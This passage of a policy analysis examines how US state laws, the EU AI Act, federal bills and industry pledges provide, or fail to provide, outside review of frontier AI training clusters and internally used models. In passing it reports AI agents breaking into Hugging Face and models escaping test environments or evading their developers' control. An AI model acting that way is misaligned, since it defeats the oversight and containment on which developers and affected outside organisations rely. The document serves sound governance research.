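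Whether IVOs would inspect training infrastructure depends on details legislators would have to write. Access to a model is enough for an evaluation, but a security review also needs access to accounts, networks and logs. The proposed standards would cover security, so they could require that broader access, but a bill that provided only "sufficient access to models" might lead to more model evaluations and few security reviews.

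The recommendations also do not make entirely clear who would be covered. The governor's announcement refers to baseline standards for all AI companies, while UA.News describes duties for major developers. If legislators reused SB 53's revenue threshold, well-funded laboratories without sales would still fall below it.

None of this had become law by late November. Legislators could introduce new bills when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

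### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Early drafts would have required large developers to hire a third party for annual audits, but the final act does not. It relies on developers to assess and disclose their own risks, much as California's law does. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the two laws with parts of the AI Act as relying mainly on disclosure.

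New York's bill, like California's SB 53, lost its audit requirement before it passed. Officials in both states can obtain documents about a private training cluster, but neither state requires anyone independent to check those documents against the cluster.

### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois kept an audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026. The bill passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5. The act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement takes effect a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

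Each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor reports on whether the developer is following its own safety framework, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article carried by Ya Libnan. The review is therefore mainly a compliance audit, with the usual limits of such audits.

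Illinois reduces one of those limits by requiring the framework to address cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of internal use, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A developer can't avoid a security audit by leaving security out of its framework, but it can still decide how much to promise. If one company commits to having two people approve every export of model weights and another commits to "appropriate controls", the auditor will have far more to test at the first.

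This gives developers an incentive to make vague commitments, which are easier to keep than precise ones. The requirement to publish the framework may discourage this, since customers, journalists and rival companies can see how little a developer has promised. It's hard to tell which effect will be stronger until the first audits.

Illinois could do more to make the auditor's work useful. SB 315 includes rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, but access can mean several things in practice. An auditor who sees only written policies can confirm that a rule exists, but one who can also read access logs and interview engineers could find out whether staff follow it. This matters especially for private infrastructure, where there are no cloud provider's records to check instead.

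The annual schedule also means that an audit can come too late to protect the weights during a training run. Suppose an auditor finishes work in March and the developer begins a 90-day run in April. By the next audit, the run will have been over for months, and the developer may have rebuilt the cluster for something else. The auditor might still find a serious weakness in whatever records remain.

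Large developers must also send regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incident reports could alert officials to problems between audits, provided the developer notices them and recognises them as reportable.

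From 2028, if the developer in the opening example met the thresholds in Illinois law, an outsider would have to check whether it followed its framework, which would have to address internal use. The audit would probably cover the research server if the framework made a specific commitment about access to unreleased weights. If the commitment were only general, coverage would depend largely on how demanding the auditor was.

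Massachusetts is considering a bill that would instead require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan. The shorter interval would help evaluators catch more changes, and they might discover that a model tends to break out of its test environment. But they would not examine how the weights are protected. According to Tam's *United States*, Connecticut has already passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The federal bills on independent audits have not become law.

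### The EU's duty to secure physical infrastructure

The AI Act deals with training infrastructure more directly than the state laws do. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A recital lists weights, algorithms, servers and datasets among the things providers can secure, and mentions controls on physical and electronic access. It also says protection should continue throughout the model's lifecycle where appropriate.

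This duty has applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. A company that trains a model for sale in Europe must protect data centres it owns just as it would protect rented ones. The harder cases are research models and models that the company uses only internally.

The Act does not define "adequate" or require an independent reviewer to confirm that the protections are adequate. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined.

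Under the code's security commitment, signatories agree to protect their models and physical infrastructure throughout the model lifecycle. Each must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and non-state outside groups. It can strengthen its protections in stages as the model becomes more capable. An appendix lists measures that signatories should take or replace with equally effective ones. These include tracking every place that stores the model weights, restricting the software that can read them, and guarding against a model that tries to copy itself out.

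The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but less so for containment, because a model in a poorly isolated test environment can damage an outside company's systems even if stronger models are freely available.

Under the code's appendix, a signatory should obtain independent external security reviews if it lacks the expertise to establish that its protections meet the security goal. Otherwise, it can rely on its own staff. The signatory first judges whether its expertise is sufficient, although the Commission's AI Office can question that judgement.

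The condition treats outside review only as a way to supply missing expertise, but outside reviewers also offer independence. A small company that has never defended itself against a determined attacker would certainly benefit from expert help. The largest developers, which have the most valuable weights, also tend to have the strongest security teams, so they are the most likely to conclude that they don't need outside review. Yet even excellent engineers may overlook a weakness they have worked beside for years, or find it hard to tell executives that a training run should stop.

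The code allows signatories to keep security reviews of the machines that hold a model in-house, but it is stricter about evaluations of what the model can do. For these, signatories generally have to use qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable.

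Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information, which could include security policies, access records and the results of internal reviews. If these are not enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, a much stronger threat than SB 53's $1 million per violation.

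These powers allow outside scrutiny but do not make it routine. The Commission has to choose a provider and ask the right questions, and it depends at first on what the provider sends. To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access under the Act through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The article on evaluations does not mention entry to a data centre, so the Commission's experts could test a model and read its code without visiting the machines that trained it.

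## Federal proposals and voluntary commitments

No U.S. federal law requires the developers of the largest models to let outsiders review their security. Under an executive order, developers can voluntarily submit some models for government testing before release. Members of Congress have written bills that would go further, and the developers have made voluntary commitments.

### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

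In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities within 60 days. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

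Participation is voluntary. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government select together for early access. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

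The model evaluation under President Trump's order shows officials how capable a model is of attacking computer systems, but the order gives them no role in checking the security of the computers used to train it. President Biden's order, since revoked, did require companies to report how they protected their training and model weights. Trump's order has no equivalent requirement, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

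The 30 days also count back from a planned release. The developer in the opening example uses its model only for internal research, so it would have little reason to volunteer the model, though it could.

The order does not mention open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so its text does not exempt them. It does not fit them well, though, because a developer that publishes weights to everyone at once may not release the model to trusted partners first. Any special treatment would have to come from the framework that agencies work out with developers or from how the NSA applies its classified threshold.

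That secrecy is the main complaint in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The public has no definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The NSA's director can also both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

There is good reason to keep some of this testing classified, since a published cyber test could help attackers and would let developers train for it. The federation's proposal allows for that by bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, and the criteria for trusted partners would become public. These changes would make the testing more credible, but it would still cover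 models rather than training environments.

### What the bills would require

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three proposals below that a member of Congress has formally introduced. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft privately.

| Proposal | Who is covered? | Who reviews, and how often? | Does review reach training infrastructure? | Does it reach unreleased models? |
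|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | An independent auditor, every year | Through the developer's framework, which must cover the security of unreleased weights | Yes, through the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | A licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months | Probably, since the IVO can request access to systems | Yes, if the developer uses them internally |
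| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | A licensed IVO, regularly | Through the framework, which must cover unreleased weights | Yes, through the framework's rules on internal use |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | In the framework, developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly research spending | An independent evaluator, periodically | The developer must secure it but arranges its own tests | Yes, mainly those much riskier than its released models |

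### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. It went to the House energy and commerce committee and the House science committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill has two layers of review. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor to check whether it followed its own safety framework. The largest would also have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the work behind it were good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, points out that this approach avoids writing detailed technical standards into law while capabilities and best practices keep changing.

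The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois, but a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, including their provisions on weight security. If those requirements were specific, vague commitments would no longer be enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines training compute to include the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't stay below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by dividing one long run into stages. Coverage under the bill doesn't depend on whether the developer owns or rents its machines.

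The financial tests are easier to avoid. A developer needs outside review only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that had spent $9 billion of investors' money on training and sold nothing would need neither an auditor nor an IVO. With $3 billion in revenue over the three years, it would need the yearly audit but not an IVO, because it would be below both thresholds for the top tier.

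The under secretary could raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them, which is strange given how quickly algorithms improve. The bill requires the under secretary to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but Congress would have to act if that required lower thresholds.

For a top-tier developer, the review could reach well into training. The IVO would be entitled to access unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers the development and storage of a model as well as its use, and it includes a model evading its developer's control. An IVO could therefore reasonably ask to see the machines used for reinforcement learning. The developer could impose security rules on the visit, but the IVO would have to describe in its report any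 material limit on its access.

The bill does not specifically mention training infrastructure, however. Its one explicit security requirement for frameworks is to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, which addresses theft better than it addresses containment. It is also somewhat unclear whether the bill covers models still in training, because it defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer could argue that a half-trained model is neither. The counterargument is that a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. The bill more clearly covers the internal research model in the opening example, because the IVO's duties expressly extend to internal use.

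The IVO applies an odd standard for a security review. It accepts a developer's safeguards if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this standard could let a more useful model pass with weaker protection. A reviewer who finds that several hundred employees can copy a checkpoint can say whether that is poor practice, but would struggle to weigh it against the model's future contribution to medicine.

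A 90-day run could still start and finish between six-monthly reports, though the bill treats the assessment as continuous. If a material change to a model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours. These incidents include loss of control of a model, however little damage it causes. An escape from a private test environment could therefore lead to an outside review before anyone was hurt.

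A shortage of qualified organisations could delay these duties, because the first IVO assessments would be due a year after the government licensed an IVO with room for a client. The bill would also override similar state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among these laws, which puts the only audits now required by law at risk.

### The Great American AI Act

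Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) in *US Federal*, and covered much besides frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the FRONTIER Act later turned one part of the draft into a bill.

The draft would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, $100 million a year and responsibility for licensing IVOs, making it more like a regulator. Large developers would have had to retain an IVO. The developers' frameworks would have covered the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight, Roll Call reported.

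In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He praised it largely because it would allow federal rulemaking. Illinois requires auditors to follow accepted standards and have demonstrated competence, but its law does not explicitly empower any agency to define those terms. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being cheap and undemanding. A federal agency could prevent that by licensing auditors and setting minimum requirements for their work.

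He had two main objections. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years, and it defined development to include everything from choosing training objectives to deciding whether a model was safe to deploy. States would have lost authority over the period when a security review of training matters most. He also found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's safeguards inadequate, since the penalties applied to conduct such as refusing access to records.

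The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the second objection. A developer would have 14 days to tell its IVO in writing how it would respond to recommendations, and the IVO would judge whether the response was adequate. The under secretary would write rules on when corrective action became mandatory. If the danger was imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use, and ignoring the order would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

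### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations to governments. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and a developer has to exceed only one of its two financial thresholds. It would cover the laboratory with $9 billion in spending and no sales, if the laboratory spent at least $1 billion of that in a single year. It would also cover a developer that did the 20,000-chip, 60-day run described earlier, if the developer exceeded either financial threshold.

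The framework addresses training infrastructure more explicitly than the other proposals. A developer would need a security programme that protects its whole development environment, including weights, training machines and internal processes, from both insiders and outside attackers. It would also have to run regular penetration tests on that environment and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found.

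The independent evaluator would receive the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, could ask questions about safeguards, and would publish its own view of the report. None of these powers would entitle it to inspect the cluster. The framework suggests that government agencies might eventually run or join penetration tests, but only as trials once the field matures. So the developer must secure its machines and have an outsider assess its risks, but it does not have to have an outsider test the machines.

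In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill based on the framework. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of catastrophe within 72 hours of completing an assessment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft also required a "robust security programme".

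Bullock called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes his reasons. He said the draft grants almost no rulemaking power, whereas the FRONTIER Act grants a great deal. He also thought the draft gives the government much weaker power to stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order that the developer would then have to contest. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could act.

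Bullock was also surprised that Anthropic's draft had no government licensing for auditors. Registration only puts auditors on a list, while licensing lets the government reject those that aren't good enough. His earlier worry about a race to the bottom therefore applies fully to the draft.

He did think it improved on the FRONTIER Act in two ways that matter for private clusters. It specified that auditors would be employed on a continuing basis, and it had better provisions on their access to information, although he thought these might conflict with the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. But under a bill without licensing, that access might go to an evaluator chosen because it would not use the access.

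Bullock also conceded that weaker emergency powers make some sense for anyone who distrusts the executive branch. Anthropic has reason to distrust it, because in June 2026 the administration used export controls to force the company's most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks.

Alex Bores, a harsher critic, said the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and, on internal use and reporting times, weaker than some existing state laws. Anthropic had written in June that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the best measures in its framework, yet the draft would override several state laws.

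Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise the wording on state laws. His statement appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the draft did respond to the summer's incidents, because it would let a court halt a laboratory's internal use of a model and require developers to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems. The June framework had treated loss of control as a reportable incident mainly when it caused death or injury. Cimino also said that Anthropic was still working on requirements for evaluators, so the part of the draft most relevant to outside review may change.

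Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

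"External auditor" could mean specialists who inspect training clusters and read access logs, or an accountancy firm that confirms the board committee met. The commitment to have an auditor does not specify which models the audit covers, what standard the auditor applies or whether the auditor must examine anything before release. Two companies could therefore meet the commitment with very different reviews.

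The pledges on embedded evaluators are more concrete. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside assessors continuing access to work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. OpenAI then reached agreements with METR and three other assessors, and Anthropic chose Faculty, a British AI company.

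Continuing access would be a large improvement on what outsiders had before. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). An evaluator with continuing access could watch a training run as it happens and would know which records to ask for when something went wrong.

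Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger group of third-party auditors with more independence but less access. The choice of evaluator sharpens this trade-off. In its framework, Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding assessor, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random. Under the September pledges, each company picks its own evaluator and can set the terms, including what the evaluator may publish, which has already caused a dispute.

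### What the companies' own frameworks promise

Compliance audits depend on what companies put in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and an explanation for each of the 780 scores.

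Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies lacked many commitments that a competitor had already made.

Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit because their frameworks gave internal auditors no role. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues suggest that when one company commits to a step, such as engaging third-party auditors, that is evidence against other companies' claims that the step is impractical.

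The study measured written commitments, not what companies did. A company with a capable internal audit team would still have scored zero if its framework didn't mention the team. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involved judgement and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Written commitments are still the right thing to measure for predicting what a compliance auditor could test. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard for an auditor to find that a company failed to comply.

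Some of the frameworks have changed since December 2025. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's 34% therefore applies to the old policy. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in. Stelling and colleagues had already found earlier revisions that weakened commitments without clear justification. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

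## How exemptions for internal and private infrastructure are drawn and defended

None of the laws, bills and pledges described so far explicitly exempts a developer from outside review because it owns its machines. When a private cluster goes unreviewed, it is usually because the rule was written for product launches or cloud customers and doesn't cover a company that trains models for itself. The closest thing to an express exemption is in the EU's AI Act, and it depends on how a developer uses its model, not on who owns the chips.

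| How the line is drawn | Wording | What stays outside | Exemption or gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start at release | "available to a third party" (Illinois SB 315) | Internal models, for transparency reports | Gap |
| Scientific research | "sole purpose of scientific research and development" (AI Act) | AI systems built only for science | Exemption |
| Internal processes | "purely internal processes" (a recital in the AI Act) | Some models that only their developer uses | Exemption, but not binding |
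| Defence work | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (AI Act) | AI systems with no civilian use | Exemption |
| Duties on cloud companies | "customer" (California's SB 1047, vetoed) | Developers on their own machines, for customer checks | Gap |
| Internal review accepted | Outside review only if in-house expertise falls short (EU Code of Practice, paraphrased) | Security reviews at companies with strong teams | Conditional exemption |

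### Duties that begin at release

Many rules attach duties to "deploying" a model, and a model that never leaves the company doesn't trigger them. Illinois SB 315 defines "deploy" as giving an outside party a frontier model to use, change, copy or build into other software. It excludes giving someone the model mainly to research, develop or evaluate it. A developer could therefore send a checkpoint to a testing contractor to run on the contractor's own machines without having deployed it. The exclusion is sensible, since a company that had to publish a transparency report before every outside test would probably commission fewer tests. But it also means a second company can hold a copy of the weights without the developer having to publish a report.

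In Illinois this affects only part of the law, because the yearly audit does not depend on a release. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after the audits begin has 90 days before the audit requirement applies to it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published.

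A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a wider gap. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that it would require developers of advanced AI systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. It would bar developers that don't comply from deploying, which it defines as releasing a system "outside the custody of the developer". A company that trained a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model to automate its own research would arguably have to cooperate with the department, but it could ignore the ban because it had no plans to release the model. Kwon and Casper conclude that the ban gives the government no way to enforce the requirement on systems that stay in-house.

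### Research, internal processes and defence

The AI Act's exclusion for science covers AI systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Under Kwon and Casper's narrow reading, the exclusion would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, but not an AI system that speeds up work on a company's next commercial model.

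Another provision excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The Act counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, so this exclusion may end when a company's staff start using the system for real work. Until then, a developer with no plans to sell could argue that its training cluster is used only for research.

General-purpose models raise a further difficulty, because the Act's scope mentions them only when they are placed on the market. A recital partly addresses this: if a provider builds its own model into an AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Internal use normally involves connecting a model to tools and company data, which turns it into a system, so Kwon and Casper expect the Act to cover most internal models used for practical tasks.

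The same recital says that the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The developer in the opening example could rely on this, since it uses its model only for internal research. A regulator could reply that research on the next commercial model is essential to a product. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, but recitals create no rules themselves, so neither side could be confident of winning.

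The Act exempts AI for defence only when it is used "exclusively" for that purpose, so a developer that supplies the same model to an army and to hospitals must still comply. SB 1047's exemption for conflicting federal contracts was even narrower. These exclusions have a practical basis, because ordinary auditors lack the clearance to enter classified sites. They would be much harder to defend if a developer used one military contract to keep reviewers away from a cluster that mostly trained commercial models.

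### Rules for cloud companies and their customers

Both Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 required cloud companies to check certain customers, but a developer using its own cluster has no cloud company to check it. Such checks come from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who its clients are and report suspicious activity.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) describe how know-your-customer checks could apply to AI. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate the total FLOP a customer has used. As a customer approached a threshold, set at first near the training compute of models such as GPT-4, the provider would verify the customer's registration, directors and real owners. It would also ask in general terms what the computing power was for, check the names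 against government lists, keep records and report high-risk cases, all without access to the customer's code or data.

The banking precedent suggests that such a scheme needs enforcement. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. Some customers then began splitting transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try something similar and want cloud companies to exchange information, though competition law may limit what rivals can share.

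Cloud companies suit this role because they keep control of the chips. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) pointed out that a provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut it off at any time. After a sale, the seller can do neither. They were writing about exports to China, but an American developer that buys chips for its own data centre is in the same position, since no other company can switch its chips off.

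Proposals became firmer about including developers that supply their own computing. In 2023, Egan and Heim mainly had cloud businesses in mind. They left open whether to include in-house computing and suggested that large technology companies might monitor and record their own use, but said the question needed more research. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues chose the term "compute provider" instead of "cloud" to include companies such as Meta that mainly supply themselves. They argued that an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by classing its use as internal or by failing to identify itself as a customer.

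Including these companies closes the definitional gap but doesn't create an independent check, because the developer would be verifying its own identity and counting its own chip-hours. Heim and colleagues saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, since both profit from rapid progress. Their examples were Google, which builds data centres for its own products, and the partnerships between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They called for extra outside scrutiny in such cases and suggested a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they thought regulators might need to license providers and keep them sufficiently independent of their customers.

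The researchers who did most to develop the cloud-based approach treat private ownership as a reason for more outside review. Their proposal has not been adopted, and the American order they hoped to build on is no longer in force.

### When a developer may review itself

The EU's Code of Practice lets a signatory keep security reviews in-house if it has enough expertise. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are even less strict, requiring only that a large developer review its own safety framework once a year. These provisions have a greater effect on private clusters, where no cloud company keeps separate records, although none of them singles out such clusters.

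### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the AI Act and its Code of Practice with SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal risk evaluation bill, as they stood in January 2026. They looked at internal deployment, the use of a model for useful work inside the company that built it. Companies often run such models with fewer safeguards than their public products. Some internal versions comply with any request, and some can read private code, change experimental software or start new training runs.

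The first gap is ambiguous scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use, and Kwon and Casper consider them the clearest attempt so far to do so. Large developers must review their risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could depend on the number of staff, the hours of use, the model's connections to other systems, or how much the company relies on its output. A research model that several hundred employees consult every day would presumably qualify, but a checkpoint that ten engineers use to prepare training tasks for another model might not.

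Another problem is that companies assess internal models at fixed points while the models keep changing. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be considerably more capable, yet no new disclosure is due if the company judged each change too small to matter. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies set the criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. They also require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but a model that changes daily can change substantially between summaries. The EU's code bases reassessment on events such as access to more tools, which suits changing models better, although the developer still decides whether a change has materially undermined its earlier safety case.

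The third gap is a lack of information. Regulators can learn about a public product from user complaints, researchers' tests and news articles, but they have none of these for an internal model. They may have the power to demand documents, but first they need to know which company to ask and about which model. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular, because a regulator can't demand the facts that would show it has jurisdiction until it has jurisdiction. New York partly solves this by making large developers register every two years, and Illinois will require disclosure statements too, according to LegiScan. Registration identifies the companies but not their models.

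Whistleblowers can fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally fall within that group, but a network engineer who noticed an unexpected cable in the data centre might not.

In Europe, regulators would mainly receive a high-level safety framework for a purely internal model, because the code requires detailed reports only when a developer places a model on the market. This conflicts with Kwon and Casper's reading of the recital. If an internal model counts as placed on the market once the company builds it into a working system, the detailed report should be due as well. Kwon and Casper don't resolve the conflict, and developers would have an incentive to prefer the reading that requires less reporting.

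Their analysis is a close reading of legal texts, and it doesn't show that any company has kept a model in-house to avoid a rule. It also predates Illinois's SB 315, which will introduce the independent verification they found missing in California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 315 also strengthens the duties on internal whistleblower reporting. Their definition of internal deployment leaves out models that are still in training and not yet doing useful work. But the problems of changing models and missing information apply at least as strongly to a training run, since training changes the weights continuously and nobody outside needs to know it is happening.

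Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, for instance whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or operates with reduced safeguards. This approach would be well targeted but would rely on companies' reports about themselves. The alternative, a mechanical threshold such as the total computing power a model uses while running, is easier to verify but can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

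### No other customers to protect

None of these legislatures wrote an exemption for private clusters, so none has given official reasons for one. Arguments for such an exemption have to come from related fields and from objections that supporters of outside review have tried to answer. Cloud security provides the clearest precedent.

The US government's FedRAMP programme checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. In 2011, VanRoekel (2011), in *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*, set out the original policy as the government's chief information officer. A footnote exempted an agency's private cloud if it met three conditions:

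- the agency was the only organisation using it;
- the cloud was inside a federal facility;
- the agency provided no cloud services from it to anyone else, including its own bureaus.

The argument for such an exemption is good. A customer of a shared cloud can't inspect the building, choose the staff or check whether the provider isolates its customers from one another, and a single failure may expose hundreds of customers at once. An outside review gives them all information they couldn't get on their own. An organisation that runs its own machines for its own use already has that information and bears the consequences of its own mistakes.

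The 2011 exemption was narrower than it sounds, however. The footnote required exempt agencies to keep complying with FISMA, the law on federal information security, and with the relevant government standards. FISMA requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security every year, so a private federal cloud was still subject to a form of outside review. A private AI cluster that fell outside the rules on outside review might not be subject to any other.

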